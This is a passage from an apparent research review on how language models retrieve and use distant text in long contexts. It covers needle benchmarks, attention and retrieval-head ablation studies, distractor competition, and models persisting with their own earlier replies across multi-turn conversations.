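*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025), short for "no literal matching", removed the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Anyone who knows that the opera house is in Dresden can answer, but searching the text for "Dresden" finds nothing. The 13 models tested did well on short texts, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as high. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

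Oskin found an even sharper drop in 2026. When a question described a passage without using any of its words, the models found the passage about 95% of the time if it was near the question, but between 0% and 16% of the time at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model tested showed this drop, including one with 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent it.

In the dinner party example from the counterfactual edit test, the line "Maya has a serious nut allergy" shares only the name "Maya" with "For dessert, Maya will have the", and her name probably occurs all over the conversation. To avoid the almond cake, a model has to find the allergy through its meaning. People rarely phrase a question in the words of the passage that answers it, so a needle that shares no words with the question is closer to ordinary use than a magic number is.

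A model that fails such a test can still reach the distant passage, and would find it if the question used the right word, so the failure doesn't come from relying on recent text, though it may look that way. One possible remedy is for the model to first write down what the description might refer to, such as a list of Dresden's landmarks. "Semper Opera House" would then be in its recent text and match the needle. Oskin also notes that a description can lead to a distant passage once the model has named the thing described. Today's leading models usually reason in writing before they answer, and the models in Oskin's experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may do much better than 16%. NoLiMa would still be a poor test of tracking, because the place where Yuki lives never changes.

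### Eight identical requests

Multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, makes shared words useless in another way. In the version that OpenAI published in 2025, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program assembles a long conversation in which a user keeps requesting short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs, and an assistant supplies them.
2. Eight of the requests have exactly the same wording, and each receives a different reply.
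3. At the end, the user asks for one of the eight, for instance the third poem about tapirs, word for word.
4. A program measures how closely the model's output matches that poem, on a scale from 0 to 1.

All eight requests match the question equally well, so the model has to tell them apart by their order. The seven other poems can also interfere with retrieving the right one, which makes the task harder than finding one needle. A model that always reproduced the latest poem would pick the right one only an eighth of the time.

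Some models have trouble with the order of distant tokens because of how they encode position. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, like many others, use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs complete a turn every few tokens and so distinguish neighbouring words, while slower pairs take thousands of tokens and distinguish regions of a document. Oskin found that beyond a few thousand tokens only the slow pairs still mattered. These models therefore find a distant token by its word and its rough region, and hardly use its exact position. Such a model would probably locate the tapir poems but have trouble telling the third from the fourth.

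The best current models have largely overcome this. On the second version of the test, with eight needles and between 512,000 and one million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, and OpenAI reports 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the scores are 100.0% and 91.5%. Each score is the model's best across the settings for how long it reasons. A model relying only on recent text could not score nearly this high, and neither could one that only looked up matching words.

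Most of the tokens that earn points on this measure are easy once the first few are right, which bears on the role of momentum. The model needs distant context mainly to choose the right poem and write its opening words. After that, its own last few words usually identify where to continue in the original, so the rest is copying, which language models do well. A wrong poem about tapirs also earns some credit for letters and words it happens to share with the right one, so a score of 73.8% doesn't mean that Sol chose correctly 73.8% of the time.

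MRCR tests tracking better than a needle test does because the model has to keep similar events in order. But nothing later in the context changes which poem was third, so MRCR doesn't test whether a model can revise earlier information, as it must when the specialist rules out Maya's allergy.

### Following links through a list

GraphWalks, which OpenAI also released in 2025, requires several retrievals that depend on each other. The prompt contains a long list of links between points, whose names are random strings of characters. The following short list shows the idea:

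- A leads to B
- C leads to E
- B leads to D
- A leads to C

In a breadth-first search, the model has to name the points a given number of steps from a starting point. For two steps from A, it must first find B and C, then look up where each leads, which gives D and E. In the "parents" task, it has to name every point that links to a given one. The only parent of D is B. The score is F1, which here measures the overlap between the points the model lists and the correct ones. A model that lists nine of ten correct points and one wrong one scores 90.

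Anthropic reports GraphWalks results in its models' system cards. Agentpedia, a website that summarises AI releases, gives the figures for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, and the older Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows them next to OpenAI's MRCR scores.

| Test | Length in tokens | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5 |
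| MRCR v2, eight needles | 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Mythos 5: 97.5 | Opus 4.8: 83.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 256,000 | Mythos 5: 91.1 | Opus 4.8: 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 1 million | Mythos 5: 79.4 | Opus 4.8: 68.1 |

The two GraphWalks tasks at a million tokens make the most useful comparison. In the parents task, a model only has to find every line that ends in a given name, which is again string matching, and Mythos 5 does it almost perfectly. It scores 18 points lower on the breadth-first search task, which covers the same distance but makes each lookup depend on the result of the one before. Distance also adds difficulty, since Mythos 5 scores 12 points higher on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so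 these figures are probably somewhat below the current best.

The names are random, so a model can't guess a plausible continuation, and recent text doesn't help unless the model has written down intermediate results. GraphWalks is therefore strong evidence against a pure momentum account. It also resembles tracking in that the model has to keep a record of which points it has reached, but the list itself never changes. A version in which later lines cancelled earlier links would test tracking more directly, and CodeLlama's mistakes when objects left their boxes suggest that this version would be harder.

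Writing down intermediate results seems to matter a lot. Allen-Zhu tested the shortest possible chain on models trained only to predict text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, including Ann, along with three statements that paired people of the same age, such as Bob and Ann. The models then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without first writing Ann's name. Most models did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, while the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. That advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the statements. Transformers can easily retrieve each fact on its own at this distance, but models of this size had trouble combining two facts without writing down the intermediate step, even when there was no extra text.

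### Where "lost in the middle" stands now

In 2023, how well models used information depended strongly on its position in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about 76% of the time when the document came first, 54% when it was in the middle and 63% when it came last. The model was right 56% of the time with no documents at all, so having the answer in the middle didn't improve its accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the document came first, so reliance on recent text alone doesn't explain the pattern.

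The MRCR scores limit how much of this effect can remain in the best models. GPT-6 Astra averages 100.0% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so it has no weak spot at those lengths. On longer texts, it loses 3.7 points. If the test asks for each of the eight replies equally often and the whole loss came from one of them, it would still score about 70% on that one. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol allows a much larger effect. Its loss of 26.2 points could come from complete failure on two of the eight replies and a slight loss on a third, or from errors spread evenly over all of them.

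Position still matters when the task is harder or the text is longer than a model's training prepared it for. Godey and Artzi saw no effect of depth up to 4,000 tokens, the training length of their models, but beyond 8,000 tokens their hybrid missed the early needles while it still found the late ones. In Oskin's experiments, models could find a passage by description only when it was close to the question. Both studies found an advantage for recent text, whereas the models of 2023 did best with the beginning, so no single curve describes how language models handle the middle of a text. A leading model in late 2026 should find a fact almost anywhere if the fact shares its wording with the question and lies well within the trained length.

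### Long medical records

Scores are much lower when a model has to decide for itself what to look for. The company Wisedocs built a benchmark from long, fragmented medical records like those professionals review for insurance and healthcare cases. A model has to combine information from several documents, and its answer passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* (2026) reports results on the harder questions, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each.

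Artificial Analysis also scores completeness and accuracy separately, and these scores show how some of the models fail. Sonnet 5.5 gives complete answers more often than any other model, 64.8% of the time, but it passes only 41.7% of the time, so about 23% of its answers must be complete but contradict the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicts the record, with an accuracy of 98.9%. But no model passes more than 43.9% of the time, so at least 55% of GPT-6.2 Sol's answers must be accurate but incomplete.

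An incomplete answer of this kind is hard to spot. For example, a patient might have seen a doctor about back pain twice before an accident, while a summary mentions only one of the visits. Every sentence in the summary is still true and follows from the one before. As with the lease, a reader would have to go through the source to notice the problem, and it is harder to notice here because the summary contains no wrong word to check.

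The low pass rates could have causes other than distance, however. A model may find every entry about the patient's back but misjudge which ones matter, or the grader may expect a more complete answer than a working professional would. One could separate these causes by giving the model only the relevant pages. If the pass rate rose sharply, the model had trouble finding or retaining the information in the full record. If it stayed near 44%, the problem would be the medical reasoning or the grading, and a better memory for distant text would not help much.

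## Does attention to distant text show whether it is used?

If a summary of a long medical record leaves out a visit to the doctor, a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether the model used that page and misjudged it or never used it at all. With an open-weight model, researchers can inspect the attention weights that the network computes over earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. These weights give useful hints, but a model can attend strongly to a passage without using it, and it can depend on a passage that gets little attention at the moment of answering. Researchers therefore can't infer context tracking just from high attention to distant text, or momentum just from low attention. Experiments that block or change the passage provide better evidence of whether the model used it.

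### Where the attention goes

Oskin measured where all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B attended as it read 2,048-token excerpts from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to attention sinks, mainly the first few tokens and newlines. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a harmless place for it because its value vector adds almost nothing to the output. In the layers Oskin tested, spreading this attention evenly over the last 64 tokens hurt predictions more than switching the head off.

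The table shows how the other 40% was divided.

| Where the remaining attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text | 3.4% |
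| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

These figures don't show whether Mistral-7B tracks the context or relies on local momentum, because its attention heads do different things and a few of them may be essential for using distant text. If all distant attention counted as tracking, the sinks alone would make the model appear to track the start of the text very closely, since the first token is the most distant one. Distant content words get only about 7% of all attention, which taken alone would suggest local momentum.

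Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and gather information about the current phrase. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and now reads "Anna", an induction head attends to "Petrova", which followed "Anna" earlier, and makes it more probable as the next token. Longer matches attract more attention. In Oskin's census, a token got 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance when it followed a one-token match, and 3.8 times when it followed a two-token match.

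An induction head can attend to distant text and still produce something like momentum. Suppose page one reads "Anna's key was in the drawer", the key is later moved to her coat, and page forty reads "Anna's key was in the". An induction head would favour *drawer*. The prediction depends on the distant text the head attends to, but the model has not tracked the key's location.

Oskin also identified 16 heads, mostly in the middle layers, that copy from an earlier occurrence of the current word, though not always the latest one. A simple forecast of the model's next word improved by about 1.6 percentage points when it copied the word that followed the occurrence the heads attended to, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points when it copied the word that followed the latest occurrence. Oskin identifies these heads as the retrieval heads described in earlier work.

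### Switching off the retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with needle tests. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head's largest weight fell on the same token inside the needle. With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

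$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Across about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. The heads that averaged above 0.1 were already present in the base models, before any training on long texts or conversations, and later versions of each model used largely the same ones.

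The score only measures attention, so Wu and colleagues also switched heads off. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 other heads at random had a much smaller effect. In one example, the needle was a sentence saying that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads switched off, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

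That answer is fluent and plausible, but it has no basis in the text the model was given. The momentum argument implies that language models in general would answer this way, yet this model did so only after a small set of heads was removed. The intact model was therefore using the distant sentence. Its ability to write a good sentence evidently doesn't depend on the heads that retrieve the right fact, which is why retrieval failures can be so hard to notice.

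Switching off the retrieval heads also lowered one model's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It hurt the model's answers when it solved problems in written steps, since each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps. It made little difference when the model answered directly, presumably because the model relied on what it had learned in training. When a model failed a needle test with all its heads intact, the retrieval heads had either attended to the wrong passage or, if the model made something up, attended mostly to the first token.

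*DeCoRe* (2024) reports that summaries by Llama 3 8B became sharply less faithful to their source as more retrieval heads were switched off. Switching off random heads also reduced faithfulness, though more gradually and variably, so retrieval heads are not the only ones that matter. Experiments of this kind therefore need random heads as a comparison, because otherwise general damage to the network could be mistaken for a loss of retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) adds some evidence from improving models instead of damaging them. It used models with their retrieval heads switched off as negative examples in training, which improved long-context performance in all four models tested.

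### Three rivals against 30,000 neutral tokens

Even a working retrieval head can miss the evidence if other text competes with it for attention. Suppose the evidence gets a score of 8 and each of 30,000 neutral tokens gets −4. (To keep the sums simple, treat each statement as one token.) The evidence's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 30{,}000\,e^{-4}} \approx \frac{2981}{2981 + 549} \approx 0.84.$$

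Now add three rival statements, each giving a different answer to the same question and each also scoring 8:

$$\frac{e^{8}}{4e^{8} + 30{,}000\,e^{-4}} \approx \frac{2981}{11{,}924 + 549} \approx 0.24.$$

Each rival takes as much attention as $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, neutral tokens, so a few sentences containing rivals can reduce the attention on the evidence as much as several novels of neutral text. Without rivals, it would take about 518,000 neutral tokens to bring that attention down to 0.24. A million would bring it down to 0.14.

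The scores are invented. In a real model they depend on training, and 0.24 may be enough for the right answer.

### Measuring length against competition

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contains one piece of evidence at a random depth, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu measured the probability that the model assigned to the right number. In one condition, the evidence is surrounded by neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). In another, it is surrounded by statements with the same wording, about things drawn at random from a list of 51 nouns. A third condition hides the neutral text from attention but keeps the evidence at the same distance from the question.

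The loss in each condition measures how much less probable the right code is than in a short context containing only the evidence and the question. It is the natural logarithm of the short-context probability divided by the probability in that condition. The table gives the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens and the right code's probability as a percentage of its short-context probability.

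| Surrounding text | Median loss | Probability compared with the short context |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral numbers | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| The same numbers, hidden | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, this model's accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral text and between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing statements. The result with neutral text is strong evidence against reliance on recent text in this task. The relevant information was often many thousands of tokens back, and the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, still used it almost every time.

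Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from rival statements, which gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns made little difference at these lengths. Liu could not separate the effects of the two kinds of statement in longer contexts, because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, and those of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average.

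The low accuracy is hard to interpret as a failure, because nothing in the design marks which of the conflicting codes is correct. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, a person would have to guess too. With exactly one rival, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average loss at 2,048 tokens was 1.37. A model that gave one code a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.07, and happened to favour the evidence half the time, would have the same average loss. The experiment shows that rivals matter far more than length in this task, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can settle a conflict when the text contains enough information to do so.

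### Does attention predict the errors?

Liu also recorded how much attention the evidence received. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short context, then averaged their attention mass on it in each of the other contexts. This average, $a^*$, was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short contexts and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing statements.

Over 126,473 trials, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until $a^*$ fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If that threshold applied to the calculation above, the loss would be near zero at 0.84 and well above zero at 0.24.

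The gap between the two predictors is partly due to the study's design. How much variance a factor explains depends on how much it varies, and the contexts in the main analysis differed in length only by a factor of four, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, while the number of rivals ranged from none to several. In contexts without a rival, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Much of its success therefore came from the difference between contexts with and without rivals.

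A rival could also lower the attention on the evidence and, by a separate route, make its code less probable. Ruling this out would require changing the attention while holding everything else fixed. Liu did not do this, and so calls the findings predictive, not causal. They all come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### When only one passage has the answer

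Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, avoided the problem of two equally good answers. They placed the passage that answered a question among others, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages were hard distractors, which were Wikipedia excerpts on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The rest were random excerpts or a repeated sentence about grass and sky.

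Accuracy fell steeply when hard distractors replaced the first 10% of the filler, then much more slowly as they replaced the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that first 10% accounted for 58% of the total drop, compared with the 10% expected if accuracy had declined evenly.

The softmax explains the shape of this curve. If a share $p$ of the filler consists of hard distractors, the attention left for the answer passage is roughly

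$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b},$$

where $a$ is the pull of a context filled with easy text and $b$ that of one filled with hard distractors, both relative to the answer passage. Gao and colleagues measured the scores in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The answer passage scored 2 to 3 points above hard distractors and 7 to 10 above the repeated sentence. With the average gap of 5.83, one token of a hard distractor takes about $e^{5.83}$, or 340, times as much attention as a token of easy filler. At $p = 0.1$, the hard distractors already take 97% of the attention that goes to filler. By then the answer passage has lost most of its share, so additional distractors have little left to take.

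If this account is right, sharpening the softmax should help, because it increases the advantage of the highest score and should therefore move attention toward the answer passage. But when Gao and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. They attribute the drop to the network having learned to work with the ordinary softmax, so that any change to it disrupts other things.

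A smaller experiment confirms that competition matters at a fixed length, but other causes may explain more of the loss here. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 passages of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. At first, the other 19 closely matched the question. Replacing 15 of them with less related passages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 24.5% to 30.5% for Phi-2 and from 22.0% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the second gain could be chance. With the answer passage alone, both models scored above 50%, so weakening the competition recovered at most about a fifth of the loss. The four close matches still in the context may account for some of the rest, as the steep early drop in Gao and colleagues' results suggests.

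### Does length do harm by itself?

Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers a model's accuracy, even when no filler competes for its attention. In their most direct test, they put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question, then blocked all attention to the filler. The model could attend only to the facts and the question, which remained as far apart as before. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions still fell by 21.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 11.8 for Mistral-7B.

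Liu repeated the experiment with two other models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens, so the effect is real, but its cause is disputed. In the river task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it. If length were responsible, the visible numbers should have lowered accuracy as much. Liu's explanation is that hidden filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions with nothing to attend to, which a model never encounters in training.

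Liu's objection also weakens some of Du and colleagues' other results. They found that performance dropped with blank spaces as filler, even when the facts came right before the question. But the blank spaces themselves seem to hurt performance. At 4,096 tokens, they lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

The objection does not apply to one of Du and colleagues' results. They gave models the values of 50 variables, followed by several thousand tokens of visible essays and a request to add three of the variables. There was no gap in the text, and the essays contained no competing values. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 96% to under 40% when about 7,000 tokens separated the values from the request, though its ability to recite the values hardly declined. This task requires three lookups and a sum, while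 the river task requires only one lookup, so length may reduce accuracy only a little in simple retrieval and much more when the model has to combine what it retrieves. Liu does not rule this out and did not test visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions beyond 4,096 tokens.

Gao and colleagues also found that longer contexts reduced accuracy in a way that competition doesn't easily explain. They shortened contexts of 131,000 tokens by removing either only hard distractors or only random passages. As the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way. When they removed only random passages, all of the hard distractors, about 26,000 tokens, remained. If those distractors were taking nearly all the attention, removing random passages should have helped very little.

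It is unclear how much of this applies to the best current models. The commercial models Du and colleagues tested were more robust than the open ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes in adding the variables, even with 30,000 blank spaces inserted in the prompt. The leading models of late 2026 also retrieve almost perfectly from several hundred thousand tokens, but nobody outside the companies can inspect their attention.

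### What attention weights prove

Researchers argued about how to interpret attention weights before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an added attention layer. One network attended strongly to the word "waste" when it classified a film review as negative, but very different attention weights, mostly on "was", gave the same prediction. Attention also agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed.

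Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. They found that such alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so their existence didn't prove that the original weights were uninformative. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended input saliency methods for finding out which words mattered, because these methods are designed to estimate each word's influence on the output.

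Attention weights in a transformer can mislead in two ways. A large weight on an uninformative value contributes almost nothing, as with the first token. Earlier text can also reach the current word indirectly, so a model that attends only to the last sentence when it answers may be getting a fact from page one through that sentence.

In one of Oskin's experiments, the model attended to distant text without using it. Oskin kept the keys of the distant text unchanged but replaced the values with artificial approximations. Between 70% and 99% of the attention to distant text still went to the passage with the needle, but the model failed to read the number in any of the 16 tests.

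*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) gives an example of the indirect route. It tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions, with the passage first, then the question, then the answer options. Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered average accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%, even though the position where the model gave its answer could still attend to the whole passage. Much of the useful information must therefore have reached the answer through the options, and someone who looked only at attention from the answer to the passage would have missed it.

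### Blocking one sentence at a time

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of attention with use. Allchin trained small transformers on lists of 32 records, with the records that determined the answer known in advance. In one task, the first record pointed to a second, the second to a third, and the third contained the answer. Allchin then let the models see only the three records that received the most attention at the point of answering. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 98%, depending on the training run. When the models saw only the three records in the chain, accuracy was 99% to 100%. In some runs, attention at the point of answering missed the middle record because the model had already worked out that step in an earlier layer and at an earlier position.

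Allchin also tested existing open models on facts that change. Each text had 16 short statements such as "The code for NARO is 4821", and two of them gave outdated codes for the name in the question. The right answer was the latest code. The table shows how often each model was right, how often an outdated statement received more attention than the current one, and how often blocking the current statement changed a correct answer.

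| Model | Right answers | Outdated statement got more attention | Answer changed when the current one was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 100% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% | 100% |

Yi-1.5-9B always gave the current code, although its attention pattern would suggest an outdated one most of the time. Blocking a random statement changed the answer in at most 5% of cases, and the current statement alone was enough to produce the right answer. Attention sinks explain only part of the mismatch. With their effect removed, the outdated statement still got more attention than the current one in 65% of Yi's cases. The models apparently retrieve every statement about NARO, and later layers sort out which code is current.

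Gemma-2-9B seems to fail at this sorting. When Allchin limited its attention to two statements, one of them the current one, its accuracy rose from 56% to at least 98%. Liu's study lacks this kind of intervention. Gemma could use the current statement well, and its errors came from the competing ones. In the other three models, outdated statements attracted just as much attention but caused few errors, so the amount of attention on the evidence does not reliably predict errors in every model.

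Allchin's texts were only 16 sentences long, and the latest statement about NARO was always the correct one to follow, so a preference for recent text would have helped the models. In Liu's task, by contrast, the evidence could come before or after the competing text.

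## When do models follow their own earlier output instead of the facts?

The outdated codes in Allchin's lists were part of the test material, but in a conversation the model itself often made the outdated statement, as when the planning assistant claimed early on that the museum closes on Mondays. Response persistence is hard to spot in ordinary chats because users usually want a model to stay consistent with its earlier replies. It becomes noticeable when new information should change the answer.

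### Getting lost in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) created such situations by splitting ordinary test questions across several messages. One question asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his hourly rate, the number he wants and, last, the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours, but the melting makes the correct answer five.

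The researchers gave 15 models about 600 tasks, including writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. Each model attempted each task ten times in every format. When the pieces of a task came as a list in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself lost little information. Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces came one message at a time. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause a drop.

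Most of the loss was in consistency. For each task, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worst (the 10th percentile). The best runs got 16% worse, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, so the same model could do a task well in one conversation and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues attribute this largely to models proposing complete answers before they had the facts, then relying on those answers too much. Two models that reason in writing, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

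In one attempted remedy, the simulated user repeated all the facts in a final message after a split conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. But GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list of facts with no conversation before it. Reliance on recent text can't explain the remaining 14-point gap, because the last message contained everything the model needed. Something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score.

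Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute these failures to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. This plausibly explains the first wrong answer, because the models had no indication in the test that more information was coming, so guessing was a reasonable response to a vague question. It explains less fully why a model does worse even after it has received every fact.

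Newer models still have the problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest in which these models lost 33% accuracy on average, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with retrieved documents. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but still lost 5.4 F1 points on average when the question arrived in pieces. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports a steeper fall on real patients' questions, where GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, but this comparison can't rule out that follow-up questions are simply harder.

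### Answers that outlive their facts

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how earlier answers affect later ones, using two kinds of conversation. In one, the user gave the facts bit by bit, as in the snowball problem. In the other, the user stated the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrected them one at a time.

Chen and colleagues first had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in each final reply resembled the reasoning in the reply before it. It rated most pairs very similar. The ratings had nearly the same distribution whether the conversation ended in a right or wrong answer, so the models stuck to bad reasoning about as much as to good reasoning. They call this contextual inertia.

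They then collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using only problems that the model usually solved when given all the facts at once. GPT-4o sorted the failures by cause and traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. Some of those replies were wrong from the start. Others were reasonable when the model wrote them but became misleading once more facts arrived. The remaining failures began in the last reply, for example with an arithmetic error.

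These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgments of finished transcripts. If the same mistake appears in two replies in a row, the second appears to come from the first, but the model might have made it independently. To find out, one has to change the earlier reply and see whether the later one changes too.

The scores also suggest that models handle explicit corrections better than problems that arrive in pieces. Before Chen and colleagues trained them, all four small open models did better on maths problems with corrected values. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 81.4% of these and 77.2% of the problems that arrived in pieces. A likely reason is that a solution with wrong numbers already has the right structure, whereas a solution to half a problem may need a different approach.

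### Agents that imitate themselves

An agent is a model that acts in steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested agents in eight environments, including a maze, a simulated household and a shopping website. Language models are good at picking up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Wan and colleagues propose that an agent picks up patterns from its own earlier replies in the same way, and so keeps imitating them when the situation calls for something new, which they call conversational inertia.

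The attention weights showed a matching pattern. When an agent wrote, say, the tenth token of a reply, its attention to earlier replies was concentrated around their tenth tokens, which appears as diagonal lines on a chart of the weights. As the history grew, the share of attention that went to the agent's own replies rose steadily, while the share that went to the user's messages stayed about the same. This suggests that the agent was following its earlier replies, but attention to a token doesn't prove that the agent used it. Agents also often write every reply in the same format, which might partly explain the alignment.

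Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across the eight environments when it could read its whole history, and 64.9 when it could read only the last six rounds. In the maze, its score rose from 39.0 to 74.0 with the shorter history. The older text clearly affected what the agent did, and it did more harm than good. If the model had already been neglecting that text, it should have gained little from losing it.

Response persistence counts as momentum but not as short memory, because the model attends to its own text from many steps back and continues it. However, cutting the history removes the environment's responses along with the agent's replies, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two caused the harm.

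### Changing only the model's own words

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a model's earlier replies. They took finished conversations in which the user had given the facts in pieces, kept the user's messages, and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They then had the model generate the last reply again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

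Replacing the model's earlier replies with a single word raised the final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample of 264, the gain was 0.069. It was 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so a shorter history does not explain the improvement. The content of the earlier replies did lower the score, but the average effect is small, and it includes conversations in which those replies were useful or made no difference.

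Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned a failure into a success. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, because each conversation had about six replacements and rerunning a model can change its answer even without edits. If every rerun had a one-in-ten chance of success, six reruns would include at least one success 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore reran some of Qwen3-14B's conversations without edits and found that editing improved results more than rerunning alone. Most single replacements changed nothing, which suggests that when a conversation goes wrong because of the model's own words, one or two replies are usually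 responsible.

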